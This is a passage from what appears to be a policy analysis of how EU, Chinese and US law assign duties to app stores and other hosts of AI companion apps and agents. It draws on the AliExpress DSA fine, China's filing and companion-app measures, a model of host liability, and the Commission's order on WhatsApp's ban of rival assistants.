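The answer makes little difference for now, because the Act's specific duties for distributors concern only *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. Most companion chatbots aren't high-risk. A distributor of a high-risk system must check that the system has the required safety marking and documents, and must not supply it if there is reason to think it breaks the rules. A July 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026).

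The amendment left most of the transparency duties on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable marks to generated content, and deployers have had to disclose deepfakes, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. App stores have no equivalent duty to check for the marks.

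Some uses of AI are illegal whoever the provider is. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion bot that pressures a lonely teenager into spending money, although a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm.

The AI Omnibus added the ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies may not put such systems on the EU market or use them there. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban targets the people who make and use these tools, but it also makes the tools illegal products. Under the DSA, "illegal content" includes information connected with selling an illegal product or service. If Apple or Google receives a clear report that a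 listed app makes fake nudes, that should now count as knowledge of illegal content, and the company would lose its exemption if it did nothing.

### What the Commission expects of app stores and marketplaces

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent formal requests for information to the Apple App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. These questions concern the stores' systems, so removing a list of apps won't fully answer them. A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

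A recent case against AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, suggests what would count as a bad answer. On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that this was the largest DSA fine so far, ahead of the €200 million fine for its rival Temu in May.

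The European Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce risk, whether or not it was responsible for any particular fake product. *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes these failures. AliExpress overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. It didn't properly assess how its recommendations and advertisements spread illegal products, or measure whether removed products came back in similar forms. It enforced its penalties against sellers poorly, so their shops stayed open. Sellers could also avoid checks by listing goods in the wrong category.

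Most of these failures have close parallels in the app stores' handling of nudify apps, including the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions and developers' misleading descriptions. Neither Apple nor Google has had a chance to defend its risk assessment in public. But the Commission would struggle to accept an assessment that relied on the stores' written rules and the number of apps removed.

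The AliExpress decision is compatible with Article 8's ban on general monitoring, because a regulator can ask whether a store's own checks work without making the store inspect everything that every app produces. Repeating the Tech Transparency Project's searches, for example, would be a targeted test of a known risk. According to Jahangir, the EU's board of national regulators has found that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments missed. That suggests the Commission will keep relying on such tests, and that stores would do well to run their own.

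The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, gives the stores a strong reason to do this. For Apple or Google, it would be more than $20 billion, far more than their likely commission on nudify apps. The AliExpress fine, which the company called disproportionate, shows that actual penalties can be large too. The Commission also treated the DSA's newness as a reason for leniency, which will be harder to do in later cases.

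But enforcement is slow. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and imposed the fine 19 months later. AliExpress had already made binding promises in 2025 about tracing its traders and other matters, but the Commission found that the promises lacked measurable targets and outside verification, according to Jahangir. After the fine, AliExpress had until 20 October to propose remedies, and the regulators then had two months to assess them. A nudify app can earn money and disappear in much less time, so victims will still depend on how quickly the stores respond to individual reports.

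## What must a host do under Chinese law?

Chinese law requires hosts to check an AI app's paperwork before listing it. The developer must first *file* the service by giving a regulator details about itself and the service in return for a registration number. App stores may not distribute an app without this number. In the United States and the European Union, by contrast, many of a host's duties begin only when someone complains or sues. Since July 2026, Chinese hosts have also had to make extra checks on companion apps.

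### From filing to inspection

Two regulators keep separate registers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content, registers AI models and algorithms. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, registers apps.

Suppose a small firm in Hangzhou builds a companion app for adults on another Chinese company's language model. The process would look roughly like this:

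1. The model provider assesses its model's safety and files it with the Cyberspace Administration.
2. The Hangzhou firm assesses the companion service, sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office and completes any algorithm filing of its own.
3. The firm files the app with the provincial telecoms regulator and receives a number.
4. The app store checks the firm's identity, its filings, its safety assessment and its documents on labelling AI-generated material, and reviews the app.
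5. After release, regulators review the firm's reports every year, and the store must act on any violation it finds.

The model filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Measures cover any technology that generates content for the public in mainland China, including technology from foreign companies. Providers must file if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This test is vague, but a public chatbot that discusses any topic would probably meet it. The filing procedure is older and comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022).

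The Hangzhou firm may still have to file if it uses someone else's model. The Chinese law firm Han Kun explains that, under separate rules on synthetic media, both the company offering a service and the company supplying the technology must file if the service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of generative AI services that have filed. An app that only calls a listed model can register with a local office instead, and must display the model's name and filing number. A store can check that number against the public list without testing the model.

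The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2023) introduced the app filing in a July 2023 notice. Developers apply online through the app store or the company that connects their servers to the internet, both of which must verify the developer's identity. Apps for news, publishing, education, film or religion also need approval from the authority for that field. If the documents are complete and accurate, the provincial office has 20 working days to issue a filing number. The developer must display this number in the app, and the store must display it with the listing.

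The notice also bars network providers from connecting an unfiled app and phone makers from pre-installing one. If a store rejects the Hangzhou firm's app because the firm hasn't filed, the firm can't legally offer the app from its own server in mainland China either. The Chinese system is therefore harder to avoid than a check that only one store carries out.

### Which hosts the rules cover

The Chinese term for such a host is *app distribution platform*. Until 2022, the main rules on apps covered only app stores. The revised rules, in force since 1 August 2022, also cover browser plug-in platforms and services that host mini-programs, according to Linklaters' *China’s new rules regulating mobile apps took effect on 1 August 2022*. A *mini-program* is a small app that runs inside a larger one, such as WeChat or the payment app Alipay, so users don't have to install it.

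Platforms must file with the local cyberspace office within 30 days of going online. They must verify developers' real identities, review apps before listing them and sort them into categories for supervision. When an app breaks the law or the platform's own terms, the platform must act, for example by warning the developer, suspending the service or removing the app. It must also keep records and report the violation to the authorities, according to Rajah & Tann's *China Publishes Revised Provisions On The Administration Of Information Services* (2022). These duties make a Chinese app store both a "bouncer", which excludes violators, and a "whistleblower", which reports them, in Kraakman's terms.

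| Rules | In force since | What a distribution platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| App provisions, as revised | 1 August 2022 | File with the state, verify developers, review apps, act on violations and report them |
| App-filing notice | 21 July 2023 | Refuse unfiled apps and display filing numbers |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents |
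| Measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Check a companion app's safety assessment and filings; refuse, warn about, suspend or remove apps that break the rules |

A platform's filing includes its business licence, its management rules and its agreements with developers, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. On 27 September 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published its first list of platforms that had filed. Its 26 entries included Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung but not Apple's App Store, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores*. A second list, with 23 companies, followed in April 2024. Alipay is on both lists, according to Digital Policy Alert, so adding the totals could count some companies twice.

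It is less clear whether these rules cover a registry of skills like ClawHub, and a regulator could reasonably decide either way. A skill adds abilities to an agent much as a plug-in adds them to a browser, which suggests that a Chinese skill registry could count as a distribution platform. But a skill may be only a page of instructions, and the app-filing procedure is designed for developers who run an internet service with a domain name or server address.

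### WeChat and outside agents

WeChat is one of the platforms on the 2023 list, so it has to check the companies behind its mini-programs. The app-filing rules also apply to mini-programs (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2023). If the Hangzhou firm released its companion as a mini-program, the firm would still need a filing number, and WeChat would have much the same duties as an app store.

WeChat would also have a practical advantage over a store, because a mini-program runs inside WeChat, which can stop it from opening for everyone, including people who already use it. But the companion's replies could still come from the firm's own server, so WeChat might find it as hard as Telegram does to notice that a developer had swapped a cautious model for an unfiltered one.

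A phone assistant might operate WeChat from outside, reading the screen and pressing buttons to send a message or pay a bill for the phone's owner. Such an assistant isn't a mini-program, and its developer hasn't asked WeChat to distribute it. The app-filing notice covers who may distribute the assistant but doesn't address whether WeChat must let it operate the app. WeChat could cite security as a reason to block it, and might also have commercial reasons.

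### Labels on AI-generated material

Since September 2025, services that generate text, pictures, audio or video have had to label the results in two ways. An *explicit label* is one that people can see or hear, such as a notice beside a picture. An *implicit label* is stored in the file's hidden data and identifies the service that made the file. Platforms where people share content must also look for implicit labels and warn users when they find one.

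App stores have narrower duties under Article 7, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A store must ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's materials on labelling. The article doesn't require the store to test whether the app labels what it generates.

A developer could therefore submit a convincing description of labels that don't work. Apple's age-rating questionnaire has a similar weakness, since it depends on truthful answers. But a Chinese store has to ask every developer about generative AI, so it should end up with a list of the apps that say they use it, which would help if the store later wanted to test them.

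The rules also let a service give users material without an explicit label if they ask for it and the service has explained their responsibilities. The service must then keep the relevant records for at least six months. If someone used the material to deceive people, investigators could in theory trace the request, provided the service knew who the user was.

### The 2026 rules on companion apps

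On 10 April 2026 five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide this kind of interaction.

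Many of the rules concern how an AI companion behaves. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or to encourage dependence. They must tell users that they are talking to AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user wants to leave, the companion must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. A companion that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye would probably break this rule.

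The measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must identify underage users and switch them to a special mode that lets parents block particular characters and limit spending. If a user shows clear signs of planning suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

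Article 25 explicitly requires app stores and other distribution platforms to check whether a companion app has completed its safety assessment and filings. If an app breaks the rules, they must promptly refuse to list it, display a warning, suspend it or remove it. Stores in other countries may choose to make such checks.

The safety assessment covers how the provider recognises users in crisis, protects children and elderly people, processes training data and handles complaints. The provider carries it out before launch and sends the report to the provincial cyberspace office. It must repeat the assessment after a major technical change, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial office reviews the reports each year and can inspect the provider's premises. The Cyberspace Administration also checks algorithm filings annually,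 according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures.

These later reviews address a weakness of checking an app only once. But a provider could still change its companion's instructions the day after approval and decide for itself that the change wasn't major. The store might not notice, because the filing and the assessment report would both still exist.

Another difficulty is deciding which apps the measures cover. A language tutor that remembers a student's family, asks about the student's day and says it misses them could become a companion. Its developer might describe it as educational and skip the assessment. The store would then have to compare that description with how the tutor behaves, which takes more work than looking up a number.

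For a popular app, an order to stop the service is a much greater threat than the fines, which are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can face such an order and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm, the maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Other laws may carry heavier penalties.

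These penalties also apply to providers, and there is no separate fine for a store that neglects Article 25. Regulators would have to use other laws against the store, such as the app provisions. Chinese stores may be cautious anyway because they depend on the same regulators for their own registration.

### Are the Implementation Opinions on agents binding?

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies published the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, a document specifically about AI agents. Sources describe its legal status differently. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls it "implementation guidelines". Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) also calls it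 guidelines, though a photo caption in the article says that the agencies "laid out rules". Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts it among three regulatory developments that show a shift towards more detailed rules.

The text of the Opinions supports Xinhua's description. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation and the Cyberspace Administration's answers to press questions. Most of the text directs government bodies to study, explore, encourage or guide something. It contains no penalties and sets no deadline for hosts to meet any requirement. The measures on companion apps, in contrast, are a numbered government order with specific duties and fines. In its answers, the Cyberspace Administration says it will "improve supporting policies" to put the Opinions into effect.

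So the Opinions set policy and don't themselves create new duties for hosts. For sensitive sectors, though, they direct regulators to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing law, so a company planning a medical agent has good reason to take them into account. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that the government's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI laws, so parts of the Opinions may become binding.

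For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions favour self-assessment by companies, reporting, industry self-regulation and "platform governance". Hosts would therefore do much of the everyday supervision. The measures on human-like interaction already impose stricter rules on companion apps, even though these might look like entertainment.

#### Registration and digital identity

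The most ambitious proposal is to register agents themselves. The Opinions call on the authorities to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and record each agent's declared capabilities. The platforms would also hold information about an agent's developer, how it runs and any certificates it has. Chinese law doesn't yet require agents to have a digital identity of this kind.

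A *digital identity* would let an agent show another service which agent it is. Suppose an AI agent tries to book a hotel room for someone. The hotel's software could look up the agent, see who built it and check whether it claims to handle payments. If the agent caused trouble, the hotel would know whom to contact. WeChat could use the same information to distinguish a known assistant from an anonymous program.

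Registration would be less useful for judging behaviour. Each entry would rely on the developer's account of what the agent does, so a malicious agent could be registered with an accurate name and a false description. Someone might also steal a legitimate agent's credentials. The Opinions recognise the need for other protections, including records of what agents do and tools to detect abnormal behaviour, but leave the technical details to later research.

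The Opinions also suggest a system for sharing security warnings about extension tools, which would presumably include skills. They mention a voluntary credit rating for developers and distribution platforms, which would penalise false advertising, hidden defects and tricks that get people to spend money. The government also wants more software stores for agents, so it is promoting these hosts while it works out how to regulate them.

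### Enforcement

Chinese regulators often enforce app rules through time-limited campaigns that each focus on one problem. In 2021 they publicly censured 1,549 apps for breaking data rules, and stores removed 514 that hadn't fixed the problems, according to Linklaters. Only about a third were removed, which suggests that most of the developers made changes when threatened with removal. These cases concerned privacy and predate the current AI rules, so they show how the system works but provide little evidence about harmful agents.

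In the same year, the authorities summoned 11 leading internet companies that had failed to complete required safety assessments. Few companies would ignore such a meeting, even though it isn't a fine, because the same officials control their registration. In December 2022 another campaign required regulators to make distribution platforms correct problems with how people find, download and use apps, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Officials can reach thousands of developers by dealing with a few dozen platforms.

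In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had taken action against more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, apps and agents, in the first phase of a campaign aimed directly at AI. Its targets included tools for undressing people in photographs and services that had not completed the required filing. The total doesn't distinguish between products that are no longer available and products that stayed after changes, or between missing paperwork and serious harm.

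Developers can also go to prison. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted two people who ran Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. The case suggests that a developer can be criminally responsible for sexual text that a model writes in private conversations, even if someone else built the model. American courts haven't settled who "provided" such text. The charges were against the app's operators, so the case doesn't settle whether a store would be liable for distributing the app.

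### Benefits and costs of checking first

The clearest benefit of filing is that somebody can find the developer. When investigators emailed the makers of nudify apps in Apple's store, some of the messages bounced. A filed Chinese app should have a verified name, a provincial regulator that knows about it and a number that connects the two. A developer could still use a front company or somebody else's documents, but would have to deceive both the host and the state.

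Registration also makes removal faster and more complete. A regulator can give every store the same filing number, and network providers can also cut off the service. Without these links, each host has to recognise the app itself, perhaps under a new name. The Chinese approach is less effective against software people run on their own computers or services based abroad. Latham & Watkins think the companion measures probably don't apply to foreign providers at all.

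The rules also do not protect people outside mainland China from Chinese developers. The companion measures and the app filing apply to services offered inside the country, so they would do little to help someone in Britain or Germany who came across one of the disguised deepfake apps that investigators traced to Chinese developers.

A serious drawback of these rules is political control. Article 8 of the companion measures bans content that encourages suicide, but it also bans "historical nihilism", a label for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version, and anything that violates "socialist core values". These bans apply to what a companion says in a private conversation. An app that talked frankly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would risk being removed from app stores, even if it treated lonely teenagers well.

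A register that lets officials quickly remove a dangerous AI companion also lets them remove a politically inconvenient one, and the store has little room to refuse. Hosts that fear for their own registration may reject more apps than the law requires. Rejecting an app about a sensitive subject does them almost no harm, but it shuts the developer out of most of the market.

The procedure is also a burden on small developers. The app-filing notice allows individuals to file, so a hobbyist doesn't need a company for that step. But a companion needs a formal safety assessment before launch, however few users it expects. Large companies can have specialists prepare it. Huawei requires developers to upload their qualification documents before they request a release in mainland China, so a missing document can delay an app before anyone reviews it. According to Qu's *Apple missing from China's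 list of 26 registered app stores*, developers also worried about the separate rule that requires app stores to give the government their own business details.

It is hard to judge from the government's figures whether these measures make agents safer, because the figures cover only filings, censured apps and products dealt with. A fall in removals could mean that developers were behaving better, that officials were looking less hard or that harmful services had moved elsewhere. Outsiders could get better evidence by searching Chinese stores for companion apps, checking their filing numbers and testing how they respond to a simulated child or a user in crisis. They could then compare filed apps with any unfiled ones that had slipped through. Without that comparison, there is a stronger case that the filing system makes developers traceable than that it makes their agents safe.

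## How would the three legal systems treat the same harmful bot?

Suppose a small developer sells subscriptions to a companion chatbot through a large app store, which processes the payments. The chatbot begins sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. A parent finds them and sends the store a report with screenshots, but the store leaves the app up for another three weeks.

In China, the store should have checked the app's safety paperwork before listing it. In the European Union, the store's legal position changes mainly when it receives the parent's report. In the United States, the store may have no duty to act, although a court could still hold it liable for processing the payments or promoting the app.

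| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before listing | No federal duty to review the app; some states have passed laws requiring age checks and parental consent | Check the developer's identity; assess and reduce risks to children if the store is very large | Check the developer's identity, filings, safety assessment and labelling documents; review the app |
| Duty after the report | No general duty to remove the app. *Unsettled:* whether payments or promotion make the store liable | Assess the report promptly; act quickly on known illegal material or lose the liability exemption. *Unsettled:* whether these messages make the app illegal | Promptly warn about, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules, and report it to the authorities |
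| Duty to monitor | None | No general duty; very large stores must assess whether their safeguards work | Continuing "daily management". *Unsettled:* how much testing this requires |
| Who can enforce | The family and state attorneys general | The European Commission, national regulators and the family | Internet, telecoms and other regulators, and the police |
| Penalty for the store | Damages or state penalties, if a claim succeeds | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for a very large store; possibly damages | *Unsettled:* the companion rules set fines only for providers, but other laws may apply |
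| Developer's right to contest removal | Mostly whatever the store offers; Section 230 blocks many lawsuits | Reasons for the decision, a free complaint and an outside dispute body | None in the companion rules |

### The three-week delay

The delay would be hardest to defend in China. Offering a virtual partner to anyone under 18 is illegal there whatever the messages contain, so the store wouldn't have to decide how explicit the screenshots were. According to City-Yuwa's translation of the companion rules, Article 25 makes stores responsible for the check before listing, daily management and emergency response. It requires prompt action but doesn't specify a number of days. Regulators could also tell the developer to stop registering new users.

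In the EU, a claim for damages would depend partly on whether the store could tell from the report that the app was illegal. The messages might break national laws on exposing children to sexual material, or the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, which applies if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The store could argue that it could not verify the screenshots. That argument would help it less with the Commission, which can fine a very large store for poor safeguards without proving that this app was illegal.

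An American family would probably have to sue. Section 230 is likely to protect the store for listing the app, so the family might argue that the store sold a defective product. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) describes conflicting rulings about goods that other companies sell on Amazon. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Amazon wasn't a traditional seller. In 2021 a California court held it strictly liable for a hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the customer. *Section 230* (2025), a legal history, notes that courts have disagreed about whether the immunity covers such claims. An app store controls its products more closely than Amazon controlled that hoverboard, but product liability law is better suited to faulty batteries than to a chatbot's messages.

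The family could lose even without Section 230. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) cites a 2002 decision holding that the promoter of a gun show owed no duty to people harmed by others, however foreseeable the harm was. A court might likewise find that a store owes no duty to people harmed by its developers.

A new lawsuit in Los Angeles may test some of these arguments. Barmann (2026) reports in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* that a mother is suing Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a companion app, over the app's sexual conversations with her nine-year-old daughter. She alleges that YouTube showed the girl an advertisement for PolyBuzz even though the account belonged to a child under 13. The girl could then download the app from Google Play, which listed it for ages 17 and up. The claims include negligence, product liability and breach of California's new law on companion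 chatbots. No court has ruled on them. The advertisement could matter because the mother can blame Google for advertising the app to a child as well as for listing it.

Other recent cases are less useful for predicting what would happen to a store. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit under the same California law, but the suit concerns Google's own chatbot. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, but OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT as well as a host.

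### A model of the store's decision

A store usually has to decide whether to remove an agent without knowing for certain whether the agent is harmful. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the law can affect that decision.

Let *p* be the store's estimate of the probability that an agent is harmful. If the store keeps the agent, it earns *V* but loses *L* if the agent proves harmful. If the store removes the agent, it earns nothing, and loses *W* if the agent was harmless. *L* could include damages, fines and bad publicity, while *W* could include the cost of losing an appeal.

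On average, keeping the agent is worth *V* − *pL* to the store, and removing it is worth −(1 − *p*)*W*. Removal is the better choice when

−(1 − *p*)*W* > *V* − *pL*,

which rearranges to *p* > (*V* + *W*)/(*L* + *W*).

The last column below applies this rule to 100 agents that each have a 10% chance of being harmful.

| *V* | *L* | *W* | The store removes an agent if *p* is above | Result for the 100 agents |
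|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | No possible value | All stay, including about 10 harmful ones |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% | All stay, including about 10 harmful ones |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 5% | The store removes all of them, including about 90 harmless ones |
| 10 | 200 | 40 | About 21% | All stay, including about 10 harmful ones |

When *L* is 5, the store makes a profit of 5 even on an agent that it knows is harmful, so better evidence won't change its decision. If the parent's screenshots raised the store's estimate from 2% to 60%, the store would remove the companion if *L* were 20 or 200, but not if it were 5.

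Heavy liability causes the opposite problem because the store pays for the harm an agent does but receives only part of the benefit. Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023), in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, use a similar model without *W* and conclude that a host will always remove too much if it is liable for all the harm and can't tell harmful material from harmless material.

For example, suppose an agent is worth 30 in total, including 10 to the store, and would cause harm of 200 if it proved harmful. The benefits outweigh the expected harm as long as *p* is below 15%. A store that pays for all the harm removes the agent once *p* reaches 5%, so people lose agents worth keeping whose risks are between 5% and 15%. If the possible harm were 2,000, as it might be for an agent that could abuse children, the best threshold for removal would fall to 1.5%.

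Appeal rights make wrongful removals more expensive for the store. In this example, a *W* of about 24 would raise the store's threshold from 5% to the ideal 15%. A *W* of 40 would raise it so far that the store would keep some agents that did more harm than good on average.

But a right to appeal has little effect if few developers use it. Grimmelmann and Zhang cite a survey about copyright complaints in which only 34% of people said they would contest a removal they thought was wrong. If 34% of developers appealed, and a wrongful removal cost the store 40 only when they did, *W* would average about 14 and the threshold would be about 11%. Developers whose income depends on an app would probably appeal more often than the people in that survey.

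The three legal systems affect different parts of the model. Section 230 keeps both *L* and *W* low for an American store that only lists an app, so the decision depends mostly on *V*. The store may then remove too much as well as too little, because it can drop a useful agent that earns it nothing or attracts bad publicity. In the EU, a convincing report can raise both *p* and *L*, while developers' rights to reasons and appeals raise *W*. A Chinese store may face a high *L* because its own registration depends on regulators, but it loses little by removing a harmless app.

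### The cost of looking

The model assumes that the store has an estimate of the risk and can't improve it. In practice, the store could pay someone to investigate. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that this makes sense mainly for uncertain cases, because a host gains little from investigating an agent that is almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful.

Suppose an investigation costs 1 and always gives the right answer, with *V* still at 10 and *W* at zero. If *L* is 200, investigating is worthwhile when the estimated risk is between about 0.5% and 90%. If *L* is 20, the range narrows to between 10% and 90%. If *L* is 5, investigating is never worthwhile, because the store would keep the agent whatever it found. A store facing heavy liability can therefore keep harmless agents it would otherwise remove, if investigating is cheap enough. But if an investigation cost 9.5 or more, a store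 facing an *L* of 200 would go back to removing every agent with an estimated risk above 5% without investigating.

Real investigations are less reliable than this, partly because a companion's behaviour can change after a test. Reports are also imperfect evidence. Grimmelmann and Zhang cite a 2005 study of copyright notices in which about a third made questionable claims and most came from senders with competitive motives. If a store removed every reported companion, developers could easily get rid of their rivals' products.

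The law can also discourage a host from investigating agents. Suppose the store owes 200 only if it knows that an agent is harmful. If it doesn't investigate, it earns 10 and has no liability. If it investigates, it pays 1 and may have to give up the 10. The store earns more by not investigating, even though an investigation could prevent harm of 200.

Grimmelmann and Zhang describe research that found this problem in the EU's older rules, which didn't explicitly protect hosts that voluntarily looked for illegal material. The Digital Services Act now protects voluntary checks, but anything a host finds can still count as knowledge. The duty to assess risks gives very large stores a reason to look, because the Commission can fine a store that avoids finding out what its apps do. Smaller hosts don't have that duty, so their incentive not to look is stronger.

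In China, a missing filing number is much easier to detect than a harmful conversation. Stores therefore have good reason to check the paperwork thoroughly, but may have less reason to spend money testing how a companion bot behaves.

### When should the host pay?

Whether a host should be liable also depends on whether the developer can pay. Hua and Spier argue that host liability is unnecessary if developers can pay for all the harm they cause, because the prospect of paying will keep harmful developers away. But a small developer may have no money, or no address where anyone can sue it. If the host isn't liable either, then in Hua and Spier's model it will accept harmful developers and spend nothing on finding them.

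They also find that the best level of liability for the host can be lower than the full harm. Suppose a harmful agent earns its developer 40 from each user but has a 50% chance of causing harm of 200. On average, it does 60 more harm than good. The developer pays the host a fee of 22 but can't pay damages. If the host had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 78 on average, more than society's loss of 60, so it would spend too much on catching such agents. Reducing its liability to 164 would bring its average loss down to 60, the same as society's.

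This calculation counts the harmful developer's earnings as a benefit to society. That may be reasonable for a trading bot that sometimes loses people's money, but it is hard to accept for a companion bot that has sexual conversations with children. If those earnings don't count, the reason for setting the host's liability below the full harm no longer applies.

Hua and Spier find less need for host liability when customers can protect themselves. If people understand the risks and can see how carefully a store checks its apps, they will pay less for apps from a careless store, so that store earns less. A 14-year-old using a companion app doesn't fit this description well. Hua and Spier include children among people who give too little weight to future harm, and parents can't easily see how well a store reviews its apps.

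Liability may also lead hosts to charge developers more. In Hua and Spier's model, a higher fee keeps harmful developers out only if they gain less from being listed than safe developers do. Otherwise, the safe developers leave first. In *Platform Liability and Innovation*, Madio, Lefouili and Jeon identify a related risk in online marketplaces that sell goods infringing other companies' intellectual property. If a marketplace raises its commission when it has to screen more, the brands the law was meant to protect may innovate less.

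Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that American judges and legislators have relied on poor economics to justify broad immunity. They dispute that market pressure is enough to make platforms police bad actors, and that liability inevitably holds back innovation. The models give good support to the first objection, at least where developers can't pay and users can't judge the risk. The second is harder to assess without knowing how accurately hosts can identify harmful agents, and at what cost. Under heavy liability, a store would remove many harmless companions if it had to guess which ones were harmful, but it need not if it could test them cheaply and reliably.

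## When do hosts shut out agents that should be admitted?

Hosts sometimes exclude harmless agents. An agent may compete with the host's own product, or the host may mistake an honest developer for a dishonest one. Better evidence of safety helps only in the second case. In the removal model above, an agent that takes business from the host has a negative *V*, so the host may want to remove it even when certain that it is safe.

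### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

In May 2022 Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface, which lets a company's software exchange messages with WhatsApp users, to businesses of all sizes. AI companies later used it to offer general-purpose assistants inside WhatsApp. The main arrivals were Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025 (Schrepel, 2026, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*).

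Meta has its own assistant in WhatsApp, Meta AI. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface to bar other companies' general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT. Businesses could still use AI for supporting tasks such as customer service, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*.

| Date | Terms for rival assistants |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to 15 October 2025 | Free replies to users' questions |
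| 15 October 2025 | Ban on new assistants |
| 15 January 2026 | Ban extended to existing assistants |
| 4 March 2026 | Access for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country |
| 13 May 2026 | Free access for one month, offered by Meta during talks with the European Commission |
| 9 June 2026 | Free access, by order of the Commission |

The companies that complained to the Commission included a French start-up, Agentik, and the developer of an assistant called Poke, according to Foo's *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025. In February it told Meta that it might impose *interim measures*, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. Meta then replaced the ban with the fee.

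At those prices, a provider whose assistant sent one user ten replies a day would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 for that user over 30 days. That is a lot for a product that many people use for free. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that rivals could not sustain the fee and that, as a result, only Meta's assistant still had access in practice (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

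The June order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. It lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

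The order restores the old terms, so WhatsApp can presumably still remove an assistant that sends spam or breaks another rule, such as the ban on adult services.

### Meta's arguments and the Commission's answers

The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee restored meaningful access.

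A WhatsApp spokesperson defended the ban on technical grounds, telling Reuters that AI chatbots had put "a strain on our systems", Pinsent Masons reported. This is plausible, since a conversation with an assistant can run to dozens of messages, while a delivery notice needs only one. But Meta sorted chatbots by purpose, not by how many messages they sent, so a new assistant with 100 users was banned while a large retailer's support bot could stay. Meta could instead have limited how many messages each assistant sent, as WhatsApp already does for businesses that many people block or report.

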